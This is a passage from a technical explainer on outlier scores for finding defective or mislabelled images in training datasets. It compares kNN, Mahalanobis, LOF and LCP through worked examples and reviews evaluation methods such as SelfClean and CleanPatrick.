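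The difference between an image and the autoencoder's rebuilt copy can also serve as an outlier score. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) showed that this error alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar images, and that adding distances between latent features improves the result. One reason is that an autoencoder may also rebuild unfamiliar images well. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tries to prevent this by compressing the latent features as much as possible while still allowing the network to rebuild normal images. Ouyang and colleagues use the autoencoder only to obtain features. LCP has a rebuilding step, but it rebuilds a trace from other traces without using the image.

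The paper's method section suggests using only the most active neurons to shorten the trace, but the MNIST experiment uses the encoder's whole output. The paper gives neither the length of the trace nor the number of neighbours, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly from the text.

### Four standard scores

To compare the formulas on a small example, suppose the trace is a single number, the reference set contains the points 1, 2 and 3, and we want to score two new images with traces 2.5 and 5. From here on, x and x_i stand for traces.

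Kernel density measures how crowded the surroundings of x are. Each of the n reference points contributes a value that is 1 at its own position and falls towards 0 with distance:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ² )

The width σ determines how far a point's influence reaches. With σ = 1, the scores are 0.70 for 2.5 and 0.05 for 5. A low score means an unusual image, which is the opposite of all the other scores here. A developer who forgets to reverse the sign will therefore review the most ordinary images in the dataset. The method works poorly on long traces. If two traces differ by 1 in each of 100 features, the kernel value is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The average then depends almost entirely on the one or two closest points and on the choice of σ.

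Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the centre μ of the reference set, and takes the spread of the data into account:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. In the example, the mean is 2 and the variance is 2/3, so the value 2.5 scores 0.375 and the more unusual value 5 scores 13.5. The formula treats the data as a single cluster, which is wrong for ten kinds of digit that form ten clusters. Ouyang and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the score's poor results on MNIST.

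The k-nearest-neighbours score (kNN) ignores the overall shape of the data. It takes the k reference points closest to x, a set called N_k(x), and averages their squared distances:

score(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖x − x_i‖², over x_i in N_k(x)

With k = 3, the image at 2.5 scores (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.92, and the one at 5 scores (16 + 9 + 4)/3 = 9.67. A higher score means a more unusual image. However, a given distance adds the same amount to the score everywhere in the data, so if people write 1 in nearly the same way but 2 in many different ways, the ordinary 2s may all score higher than a fairly odd 1. The score also depends on k, and no value of k is right in general.

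The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for such differences in density. It defines the local density of a point as the inverse of its average distance to its neighbours, and then divides the neighbours' densities by that of x:

lrd(x) = k / Σ d(x, x_i)

score(x) = (1/k) · Σ lrd(x_i) / lrd(x)

A score near 1 means that x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high score means that it is more isolated than they are. The example needs k = 2 because each reference point has only two others as neighbours, and the scores are 0.42 and 2.08. In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, a smaller local density raises the score, although their text says that outliers score higher because their local density is larger. Correcting for density can also make an unusual image look normal, because the ratio stays close to 1 if the image's nearest neighbours are isolated too.

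### Local conditional probability

LCP tries to rebuild the trace of x as a weighted average of its neighbours and uses the squared error as the score:

score(x) = ‖ x − Σ w_i x_i ‖², with Σ w_i = 1

The paper prints the first formula without the summation sign, but the text calls it a linear combination. The weights are what distinguishes LCP from a simple distance to the neighbours' mean. In equation 10 each weight is a neighbour's share of the total:

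w_i = d(x, x_i) / Σ d(x, x_j)

The paper calls d a distance but says it is usually the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²), which shrinks as points get farther apart, so near neighbours get most of the weight. For the image at 5 and σ = 1, the weights of the points 1, 2 and 3 are 0.002, 0.076 and 0.922. The rebuilt value is 2.92 and the score is (5 − 2.92)² = 4.33. The image at 2.5 is rebuilt as 2.27, which gives a score of only 0.05.

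Equation 11, the final version of the score, restricts the sum to the k nearest neighbours and also changes the weights:

w_i = ( ‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ_i² ) / Σ ( ‖x − x_j‖² / 2σ_j² )

The printed formula omits the exponential function and the minus sign, so it gives the largest weight to the most distant neighbour and no weight to a reference point identical to x. With this formula, the image at 5 has weights of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 for the points 1, 2 and 3, and its score rises to 11.65. The score for 2.5 rises to 1.51.

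| Score | Trace 2.5 | Trace 5 | Unusual images score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.70 | 0.05 | low |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.375 | 13.5 | high |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 9.67 | high |
| Local outlier factor (k = 2) | 0.42 | 2.08 | high |
| LCP, Gaussian weights | 0.05 | 4.33 | high |
| LCP, equation 11 as printed | 1.51 | 11.65 | high |

Every row ranks 5 ahead of 2.5, so the misprint (if it is one) does not harm the ranking here, but it can elsewhere. A new image with a trace of 3, identical to a reference point, scores 0.25 with Gaussian weights but 3.24 with the printed ones, more than twice the score of the image at 2.5. Ouyang and colleagues probably used Gaussian weights in their experiments, since they say distant points have no significant influence and refer to equation 10 when computing the MNIST scores. Anyone who implements equation 11 as printed will therefore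 be using a different method.

LCP also depends on σ. When σ is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest neighbour and LCP approaches the squared distance to that point, while a very large σ evens out the weights, so LCP approaches the squared distance to the neighbours' mean. Ouyang and colleagues set σ with the binary search from t-SNE, a technique for visualising complex data. In t-SNE, the search widens σ around isolated points until it reaches a chosen effective number of neighbours. They don't report the number they used.

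LCP can miss a corner case that lies in a gap in the data, because it gives a low score to an image whose neighbours lie evenly on both sides. Suppose an image is at 5 and its two nearest neighbours are at 1 and 9. Each neighbour gets a weight of one half, so the rebuilt value is exactly 5 and the LCP score is 0, the lowest possible. The kNN score is 16. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 might have the same problem. Real traces have many features and the neighbours will seldom balance exactly, so the LCP score will usually be too low rather than zero. It would still be sensible to run kNN alongside LCP and look at images that only one of them ranks high.

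### The AUC tables

The table shows each score's AUC for distinguishing a dataset's own images from foreign ones, which are either random noise or images from another dataset converted to the same format.

| Dataset and foreign images | Kernel density | LOF | Mahalanobis | kNN | LCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 0.9822 | 0.9416 | 0.9581 | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.9787 | 0.9328 | 0.8794 | 0.9713 | 0.9962 |
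| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.9878 | 0.9906 | 0.9858 | 0.9788 | 0.9880 |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 0.9984 | 0.7013 | 0.9012 | 0.9789 | 1.0000 |
| Traffic signs, noise | 0.7020 | 0.7492 | 0.7128 | 0.6052 | 0.7703 |
| Traffic signs, MNIST | 0.7175 | 0.9593 | 0.9790 | 0.9729 | 0.9985 |
| Traffic signs, CIFAR-10 | 0.6263 | 0.7874 | 0.6244 | 0.8620 | 0.9147 |

LCP has the highest AUC in six of the seven rows. The exception is CIFAR-10 against noise, where LOF reached 0.9906 and LCP 0.9880, although Ouyang and colleagues write that LCP did best there too. This tiny difference may well be chance, since the paper reports a single value per cell and no repeated training runs. LCP's consistency is more impressive, because each of the four older scores is the best of the four in at least one row but does badly in another. For example, LOF drops to 0.7013 on CIFAR-10 against MNIST, where kernel density reaches 0.9984.

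The AUC of 0.7703 for separating traffic signs from noise is surprisingly low. It means that, on average, 23% of the real signs get a higher outlier score than an image of pure noise. No human would make that mistake, and all five scores did poorly, so the features are probably at fault. An autoencoder learns to represent signs, but nothing in its training determines where the features of a noise image will fall, so they may fall in the middle of those of the signs.

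Even a perfect AUC in this test can't be evidence that LCP finds corner cases inside a dataset, because the AUC depends only on how digits rank against foreign images, not on how digits rank against each other. On MNIST against noise, the AUC is 1.0000, which (up to rounding) means that every noise image scored higher than every digit. Shuffling the scores among the digits wouldn't change this AUC, even if the neatest digit swapped scores with the most mangled. When a mangled digit outranks a foreign photograph, this lowers the AUC, although a reviewer would want to see that digit.

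The test is also rather easy. MNIST images are mostly black, so measuring average brightness would separate many photographs from digits, but the paper has no such baseline. Testing on images from other datasets is standard practice in this field. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use it to distinguish OOD detection from open-set recognition, which tests on unknown classes. They also found that Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a classifier with examples of outliers, was nearly perfect on the usual small benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the test outliers.

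The pictures of high-scoring examples in the 2023 paper look convincing, but without a count we don't know how many of the top 100 were defective or how many defective images the ranking missed.

### Scoring a training set against itself

Test images are easy to score because the developer can compare them with the training set. To find odd images within the training set, the developer has to compare the set with itself, so the reference points for each image include that same image, at distance zero.

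Suppose the dataset consists of the points 1, 2, 3 and 5, and we score the 5 with k = 3. If the 5 counts as its own neighbour, its kNN score is (0 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.33 instead of 9.67. LCP with Gaussian weights is affected much more. The 5 itself, at distance zero, gets most of the weight, so the rebuilt value is 4.73 and its LCP score falls from 4.33 to 0.07. A developer should therefore exclude each point from its own neighbours, which in most software means requesting k + 1 neighbours and dropping the nearest. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention this step, nor whether the high-scoring images they show come from the training or the test data.

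Duplicates cause the same problem even after this correction. The German traffic-sign data come from video, so the training set contains many successive pictures of the same physical sign. The nearest neighbours of a blurred picture are likely to be the blurred pictures taken just before and after it. In such a dataset the developer has to exclude the whole sequence.

The autoencoder was also trained on every image in the training set, so it may have learned to give a strange one an ordinary trace. The developer can avoid this with held-out folds, splitting the training set into, say, five parts, training an autoencoder on four, scoring the fifth against those four, and repeating until every image has a score from an autoencoder that wasn't trained on it. All pictures of the same physical sign have to go into the same part. The five autoencoders produce features on different scales, so merging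 the ranks within each part is safer than merging the raw scores. With an encoder pretrained on other data, the developer doesn't need to retrain and only has to keep each image, and any related images, out of its own reference set.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, similarly used cross-validation to clean a collection of 3.1 million images of small objects, mostly food, from an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on some subsets, evaluated them on others, and had people inspect the images flagged as suspicious. They used classifiers rather than distances between features to flag images, but they held images out for the same reason.

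### When defects hide one another

Held-out folds don't help if the same defect occurs in every fold. Outliers in the reference set then make other outliers look normal, which statisticians call masking.

With kNN, a few similar defects are enough to cause masking. A single image at 10, compared with the points 1, 2 and 3, has a score of 64.67. If three more images with the same defect lie at 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2, they become its nearest neighbours and its score drops to 0.02, lower than that of an ordinary image between 2 and 3. A larger k helps only if it exceeds the number of similar defects, which the developer doesn't know in advance. With the Mahalanobis distance, outliers in the reference set shift the centre towards themselves and inflate the variance. If the 5 in the earlier example belongs to the reference set, its score is 2.31 instead of 13.5. With four points and one feature, no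 score can exceed 3, however far away the outlier is.

In *Beyond Clean Training Data*, Li, Kang and Kim (2025) mixed handwritten letters into the MNIST training digits and tested how well several detectors could still tell letters from digits. One detector, DB, uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over an image's latent features, to estimate how probable the image is. Another, VOS, also trains on artificial outliers.

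| Letters in the training data | AUC, DB | AUC, VOS | AUC, DB with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | not in this series |
| 1% | 0.781 | 0.848 | 0.914 |
| 2% | 0.757 | 0.823 | 0.886 |
| 5% | 0.592 | 0.721 | 0.824 |
| 10% | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.698 |

One letter per hundred images was enough to ruin a perfect result, and at 10%, DB performed close to guessing. The last column shows the results with the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. All training images start with the same weight. During training, the program estimates what share of them are outliers and gradually reduces the weight of those with high scores. This recovers much of the lost performance.

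The experiment is close to a worst case, because the letters in the training data came from the same collection as those in the test. Defects that hardly resemble one another, such as one cropped image, one blurred image and one with a thumb over the lens, should mask each other much less. The loss was also smaller where the detector was already weak. For CIFAR-10 with 1% face pictures, DB's AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.59. The experiment didn't test LCP or kNN directly, but it gives a reason to worry most about systematic defects, such as a camera that blurred every picture for a week.

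There are simpler options than reweighting. A developer can remove the worst images after the first review and score the rest again, which may reveal others that they had masked. The developer can also compute the centre without the most distant examples. The most reliable option is to use a small reference set that people have checked image by image, though any valid image of a kind missing from the set will look like an outlier.

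### One reference set or one per class

Ouyang and colleagues compare each image with the whole training set. The alternative is to compare it with each class separately. Suppose one class has the traces −1, 0 and 1, another has 9, 10 and 11, and an image lies at 5. Because 5 is also the global mean, that image gets a global Mahalanobis score of 0, while a typical image at 0 gets 0.97. With one centre per class and a shared variance of 2/3, the image at 5 scores 37.5 and the typical one scores 0. The two methods rank the images in opposite order, and only the class-wise ranking is useful here.

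Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual class-wise version. It computes a mean μ_c for every class c and takes the distance to the nearest one:

score(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, because a separate matrix for each class would have too many entries to estimate. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from the roughly 1,300 training images per class in ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Sharing Σ assumes that all classes spread out in the same way.

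A reviewer can compare an example with the nearest class or with the class on its label, which may differ. A clear 7 labelled "1" is close to the other 7s, so it looks normal when compared with the whole dataset or with the nearest class. It stands out only when compared with the 1s, so the labelled class is better for finding label errors. If many labels are wrong, however, the class centres also shift, and masking recurs within each class. Surprise adequacy, which Ouyang and colleagues modified in 2021, also compares an image with individual classes.

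Class-wise references are less reliable for small classes, because each class centre is computed from few images. Global kNN has a different problem with small classes. If a class has five images and k is 20, at least 16 of each image's neighbours belong to other classes, so the whole class may rise to the top of the list even though its images are rare valid examples, not defects.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is a compromise that subtracts the global score from the class-wise one. This is meant to discount whatever makes an image unusual for the dataset as a whole and keep what makes it a poor fit for its class. Its inventors designed it for outliers that resemble the normal data, and the results of Krumpl and colleagues are consistent with that. They report the false-positive rate, which here is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of normal images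 through. The relative version accepted 45% of images of unfamiliar kinds of food, compared with 48% for the ordinary version. It accepted 43% of images of non-food objects such as glass and stones, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. Odd images within a dataset are more like the unfamiliar food, which slightly favours the relative version, but neither experiment tested dataset cleaning.

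### Features and detectors in 2025 and 2026

For photographs, most recent comparisons take features from a large network pretrained on millions of images, instead of starting with an autoencoder trained on the dataset itself, as was once usual. The choice of network strongly affects the results. Müller and Hein tested 44 networks with the same class-wise Mahalanobis score, and the false-positive rate ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%.

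They traced much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, so the vectors in a class should have about the same length. In many networks, however, the lengths varied widely, and images with short vectors got low outlier scores whether they were normal or not. Black or single-colour images, which activate few neurons strongly, therefore often passed as normal. With the SwinV2 network, the detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple artificial images like these.

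Mahalanobis++ first divides every feature vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and only the direction remains. With this change, SwinV2 failed none of the 17 tests. False alarms were also spread more evenly over the classes. When the threshold rejected 5% of the normal images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the change and from 728 after it. A reviewer therefore sees fewer classes that fill the top of the list only because their feature vectors are long.

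Wang and colleagues found that scores sensitive to vector length did best in their experiments. Those scores come from the classifier's outputs, where a short vector counts as a sign of an outlier. In a Mahalanobis score, a short vector tends to make the image look normal instead, so discarding the length doesn't necessarily contradict their finding. Müller and Hein add that outliers don't have shorter vectors in every network.

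The table gives average false-positive rates, in percent, from the two largest comparisons. Müller and Hein used five sets of foreign photographs, and Krumpl and colleagues used their industrial images with two types of network.

| Detector | What it uses | Müller and Hein | Krumpl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | classifier output | 52.7 | 62.3 |
| kNN | features | 48.9 | 29.1 |
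| Mahalanobis, class-wise | features | 42.5 | 32.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| ViM | features and output | 41.9 | 26.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | normalised features | 34.9 | not tested |
| GRAM | correlations between neurons in several layers | not tested | 14.0 |

Scores based on features beat the classifier's own confidence in both columns, but kNN is behind Mahalanobis on the photographs and ahead of it on the industrial images. Krumpl and colleagues think that uniform pictures of single objects produce tidier features, which suits feature-based scores. They found no clear advantage in larger networks, and they warn against relying on AUC. ViM had an AUC of 0.936 on non-food objects, yet it accepted 32% of them when set to accept 95% of normal images, and 57% when set to accept 99%. Mahalanobis-type scores have performed well on newer and harder data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*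 (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), they were the best of 21 detectors for six of eight networks.

Most of these features come from classifiers, which need labels. A team that doubts its labels may prefer a self-supervised encoder such as DINO, which learns from unlabelled images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports good results for a refined Mahalanobis score on DINO features, but compares it only with detectors that need no classifier. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares encoders on photographs of damaged and undamaged products, given only one undamaged example. DINOv3 did best. Its predecessor DINOv2 reached an AUC of 0.952 for whole images, while CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, was well behind and an older convolutional network came last. This test is closer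 to the search for defective images than tests that use images from other datasets, but it involves damaged products rather than faulty photographs, such as badly cropped ones.

For ordinary photographs, the evidence therefore favours DINOv2 or DINOv3 features scaled to unit length, with kNN where there are no reliable labels and class-wise Mahalanobis where there are. An autoencoder still makes sense for small tasks like MNIST and for data unlike anything on the web, such as sensor readings drawn as images. However, DINO features may be less sensitive to the defects that a quality review is meant to find, because DINO learns partly by giving similar features to differently cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of the same picture. A developer can check this in an afternoon by cropping or blurring a hundred good images, adding them to the dataset and seeing how high they rank with each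 set of features.

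## Reviewing the highest-scoring images

Once every image has an outlier score, reviewers have to look at the highest-scoring images and work out what, if anything, is wrong with each. They also need a rule for when to stop, because the scores rank the images but don't separate good ones from bad ones.

### How far down the list to read

The simplest rule is to review a fixed number of images, such as the 500 with the highest scores. The team then knows in advance how long the review will take. At 20 seconds per image, each reviewer needs a little under three hours. But the fixed number doesn't depend on how many defects the dataset contains, so reviewers may stop while many defects remain or continue long after they have found the last one.

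A percentile cut-off, such as the top 1%, flags more images in a larger dataset but has the same weakness. In a collection of 10,000 images, it flags 100 whether the collection contains 5 defective images or 2,000. In one experiment, *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) used the cleaning tool Fastdup to remove dark, bright, blurred and duplicate images, but kept the outliers because Fastdup selects a fixed proportion of any dataset.

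A cut-off based on the median absolute deviation adapts to the scores. The developer takes the median score, works out how far each score lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. For the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 20, the median is 2 and the distances are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 18, with a median of 1. A cut-off four deviations above the median is 2 + 4 × 1 = 6, which flags only the 20. The same rule with the mean and standard deviation would miss the 20, because that score raises the mean to 4.6 and the standard deviation to 6.3, moving the cut-off to about 30.

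A weakness of this rule is that the number of images it flags depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve, it flags about 35 in 10,000 by chance. Scores built from squared distances, such as kNN, often have a long right tail. With an exponential distribution, which has such a tail, the rule flags about 730 in 10,000 even if nothing is wrong with any of them. Taking the logarithm of the scores first often helps. The multiplier of four is only a convention.

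The right cut-off also depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) studies people who appear in both the training and the test data of face-recognition systems. Missing such a person makes the system look more accurate than it is, while wrongly removing someone shrinks the test set by one person. The researchers set their cut-off at a low false-positive rate and had people check the flagged cases to measure how many were real. In a manual review, a false alarm takes a reviewer 20 seconds to check, so the cut-off can be much looser than one for automatic removal.

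Human checks can also help a team decide when to stop reviewing. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes a search for wrong labels in ImageNet based on the agreement of two strong classifiers. The researchers plotted precision, the share of flagged images that people confirmed as mislabelled, against the share of the dataset flagged. Precision rose with the models' confidence. A team can draw the same curve for an outlier score by reviewing images in batches of 100 and counting the real problems in each. When a batch contains hardly more problems than a random sample of the same size, the ranking is no longer useful and the team can stop. For most reviews this rule is better than any formula, with the budget as an upper limit.

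### Why most flagged images may be fine

Even a good detector flags mostly harmless images if the targets are rare. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains 83 targets, the number of MNIST test images that the network in the 2021 study got wrong. An invented detector finds 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm for 2% of the other images:

- hits: 0.95 × 83 ≈ 79
- false alarms: 0.02 × 9,917 ≈ 198
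- precision: 79 / (79 + 198) = 79 / 277 ≈ 28%

A reviewer who expected a 95% success rate will be disappointed, since almost three out of four flagged images are not targets. The detector isn't at fault. With 830 targets the same detector would have a precision of 81%, and with 8 it would be below 4%. In general, if π is the share of targets in the dataset, r the share of them that the detector finds and f the false-alarm rate,

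precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A precision of 28% is still good enough to make manual review worthwhile. Reviewing 277 images takes about an hour and a half and finds 79 of the 83 targets, while reviewing all 10,000 takes more than 55 hours. Deleting the 277 images without looking at them, however, would also remove 198 that are not targets.

### What the 2023 paper's images look like

Ouyang and colleagues' 2023 paper shows incomplete digits, cropped animals and blurred traffic signs that look like plausible problem cases. But the descriptions are the researchers' readings of a few selected pictures, without counts or ordinary images for comparison. Suppose 40 of the 100 highest-scoring traffic signs are dark. If 35 of 100 randomly chosen signs are also dark, the score hardly responds to darkness, but if only 3 are, it responds strongly. A count from the highest-scoring images therefore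 means little without a count from randomly chosen ones, especially for common defects.

Ouyang and colleagues write only that darkness, blur and obstruction "might be the reasons" for the traffic signs' high scores. They are less cautious about CIFAR-10, where they argue from the look of the images that cropped pictures contain less information and are therefore a risk in training and testing. A photograph that shows only the head and neck of a horse has lost information, but most people would still call it a horse, and a classifier may too.

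All the defects they name are in the pictures themselves, and they don't discuss whether the labels are right. A digit that resembles another digit could be an ambiguous example or a label error, and the figure can't show which. The obstructed sign could likewise be mislabeled, or it could be a valid example of something a car will meet every day.

### Sorting the flagged images

To get from "this looks odd" to a usable record, a reviewer can put the same five questions to every image:

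| Question | What the reviewer does | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object identifiable? | names the class before seeing the label | no class fits: off-topic; two classes fit: ambiguous |
| Is the label right? | uncovers the label and compares | a clear image of another class: label error |
| Is information missing? | notes cropping, blur, darkness or obstruction | a defect, which may or may not matter |
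| Is the input in the intended domain? | checks the written description of the domain | inside: a rare valid example; outside: collected by mistake |
| Is it one of a cluster? | looks at its nearest neighbours and their origin | copies, or a shared cause such as a faulty camera |

A reviewer who sees the label "7" first will find a 7 in almost any scrawl, so the label should stay hidden until the reviewer has written down a class. The question about missing information comes after the one about identity because a blurred image that people can still read needs different treatment from one they can't read.

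For example, a dark, blurred traffic sign might appear near the top of the list. The reviewer reads it as a 50 km/h limit, which matches the label. Information is missing, but the image is in the intended domain because the system has to work at night. Its nearest neighbours are 20 other pictures of the same sign from the same drive. The reviewer should record it as "rare valid example, one of 21 pictures of one physical sign", which is more useful to the next person than "blurred".

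Reviewers often need more categories for a label than right or wrong. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* sorts suspicious ImageNet labels into five groups: wrong label, several objects, similar class, subclass and superclass. A photograph of a dog on a sofa with the label "sofa" belongs in the second group, and calling it a label error would be harsh. Reviewers also need to know how sure they must be before reporting a label. If one reports every doubtful label and another only the impossible ones, their counts will differ even if they see the same things in the pictures.

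### Blind review and a random sample

A reviewer who knows that an image is ranked the third most suspicious of 10,000 will look for something wrong with it and probably find it. Reviewers should therefore not see the scores or ranks, and the flagged images should be mixed with a control sample from the rest of the dataset. Two people should judge each image and record their answers before discussing it. If they disagree, a third person can decide, but the disagreement is worth recording because the image may be ambiguous.

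For their industrial dataset, Krumpl and colleagues marked each image as accepted or rejected, class by class, and repeated this until they found no more outliers. They then checked all the rejected images by hand. Finally, people who had taken no part in collecting or cleaning the data reviewed all of it, partly to measure how many errors the cleaning had introduced. A smaller team may not be able to do a full second review, but it can ask an outsider to review a sample.

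The control sample shows whether the ranking works and gives a rough idea of how many defects remain further down. Suppose reviewers find 30 defective images among the 100 highest-scoring of 10,000, and 2 in a random sample of 100 from the rest. The top 100 have 15 times as many defects as the sample. But 2% of the remaining 9,900 images is 198, so most of the defects would still be outside the top 100. This estimate is very uncertain, since 2 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, or about 24 to 700 images. Even a control sample with no defects only makes it likely that the rate is below about 3%.

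### SelfClean

The most thorough tests of ranking and review come from a research group that works mostly on skin images. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2024) presents SelfClean, a method that produces separate rankings for off-topic images, label errors and near-duplicates (copies of an image or different pictures of the same object).

SelfClean first trains a self-supervised encoder, usually DINO, on the dataset under review, including its faulty images. It then scales every feature vector to length one and defines the distance between two images as (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity of their vectors. It uses these distances to compute three scores, and a low value on any of them is suspicious.

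For off-topic images, the program starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Images that stay in small clusters until late in this process rank first. This can bring a small group of similar faulty images to the top, where kNN might let them hide one another. For near-duplicates, the program sorts all pairs of images by distance. For label errors, it compares the distance m₌ to the nearest image with the same label and the distance m≠ to the nearest image with a different label:

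score = m≠² / (m₌² + m≠²)

Suppose an image of a clear 7 is labelled "1". The nearest image labelled "1" is at distance 0.4, and the nearest one with another label, a 7, is at 0.1. The score is 0.01/0.17, or 0.06. With the correct label, the distances would swap and the score would be 0.94. This score is close to the self-distance version of surprise adequacy, computed with the recorded label.

Gröger and colleagues planted problems at a rate of 5% in three datasets: STL-10 (photographs), a collection of X-rays of body parts, and DDI (skin images). The table shows the results for off-topic images, which were either unrelated X-rays or heavily blurred copies. ECOD is an older outlier detector that looks for extreme values in each feature, here using features from a network trained on ImageNet. Average precision (AP) is the average of the precision measured at each off-topic image's position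 in the list. A random order gives an AP of about 5%.

| Dataset and planted images | AUC, ECOD | AUC, SelfClean | AP, SelfClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, X-rays | 0.684 | 0.984 | 55.1% |
| STL-10, blurred | 0.022 | 1.000 | 97.9% |
| Body parts, other X-rays | 0.814 | 0.956 | 53.3% |
| Body parts, blurred | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| DDI, X-rays | 0.928 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| DDI, blurred | 0.236 | 0.868 | 32.6% |

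Reviewing only the highest-scoring images can miss visible defects. ECOD gave nearly all the blurred photographs lower outlier scores than the sharp ones (AUC 0.022), so a reviewer working down the list would have seen them last. Blur removes detail, which probably leaves an image with few extreme feature values. The experiment did not include kNN or LCP.

SelfClean's good results on blur partly ease the concern that DINO's training could make its features insensitive to blur. Removing some of the distortions used in that training made SelfClean worse at finding off-topic images, but the test used X-rays among photographs, so it provides little evidence about blur.

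Because planted problems are tidier than real ones, Gröger and colleagues also asked people to check the rankings. For two general and two medical datasets, reviewers judged the 50 top-ranked images or pairs and 50 random ones without seeing the ranks. They confirmed significantly more problems in the top 50 in nine of the twelve comparisons. Agreement with the ranking was weakest for off-topic images, which are closest to what a general outlier score is meant to find. Within the top 50, the first 25 had significantly more problems than the second 25 in six of ten comparisons. The ranking is better at separating the top 50 from the rest than at ordering images within the top 50, so the difference between 5th and 45th place doesn't mean much.

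The paper also measures how much work a ranking saves. The fraction of effort is the number of images a reviewer has to inspect to find a given share of the problems, divided by the number needed in random order. In a version of STL-10 with all three problems planted, the average was 20% for off-topic images, 22% for label errors and 2% for near-duplicates. With ECOD it was over 500% for off-topic images, so a reviewer would have had to inspect, on average, more than five times as many images as in random order.

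*Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (2025) applies SelfClean to sound recordings and also reports savings, averaging 63% for off-topic samples, 95% for label errors and 97% for near-duplicates. On real industrial recordings, many of the apparent false alarms for off-topic samples were unusually short or had background noises such as a laboratory door closing. The researchers admit that these could reasonably count as off-topic, so a precision figure for off-topic samples depends partly on how the instructions define them.

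Rare valid examples could also fill the top of the list. Gröger and colleagues tested for this by checking whether images of particular groups of patients were ranked as more suspicious. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, the darkest of six skin types makes up only 3.8% of the images, but the AUC for ranking those images above the others was 0.51, almost exactly chance. Some very small groups in a set of chest X-rays had AUCs of up to 0.65, which may be noise.

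SelfClean can also run without reviewers. It models the distribution of clean images' scores and flags images whose scores are too low to fit that distribution. With cautious settings, it estimated that off-topic images and label errors each made up less than 1% of Fitzpatrick17k, and near-duplicates about 15%. Later manual checks of the same dataset gave very different numbers.

### CleanPatrick

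Measuring how well a ranking finds real problems requires knowing where all the problems are. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues tried to find them in Fitzpatrick17k by having people look at every image. The dataset has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases, with labels from the atlas captions. The 933 medical crowd workers gave 496,377 yes-or-no answers, about ten for each image or pair of images.

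The workers answered three questions: whether the picture belonged in a dataset of skin conditions, whether two pictures were near-duplicates, and whether the label was clearly wrong. The instructions for the last question were not to report a diagnosis that was unlikely but possible. Comparing every pair of images would have required 137 million judgements, so the workers saw each image only with its nearest neighbour in DINO features. Further rounds linked the confirmed pairs into larger groups.

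Crowd workers vary in skill, so a simple majority vote would give too much weight to the weak ones. Gröger and colleagues instead estimated an ability c for each worker and a value b for each image, and modelled the probability of a "yes" as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cb))

A positive b means the image has the problem, and a b near zero means the case is hard. If b is 1, a worker with an ability of 2 says yes with a probability of 0.88. A worker with an ability of 0 says yes half the time whatever the image shows, so those votes carry no information. Three dermatologists then judged 400 examples of each problem type, and the researchers used these judgments to set the threshold for counting an example as a problem.

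This procedure identified 613 off-topic images (4%), 3,556 cases of near-duplicates (21%) and 5,346 images with label errors (32%). The off-topic images included diagrams, laboratory equipment and pictures too blurred to use. Many near-duplicates were thumbnails of other images in the set. The 3,556 cases are probably pairs, because the near-duplicate groups listed in the paper add up to 5,625 images, a third of the dataset.

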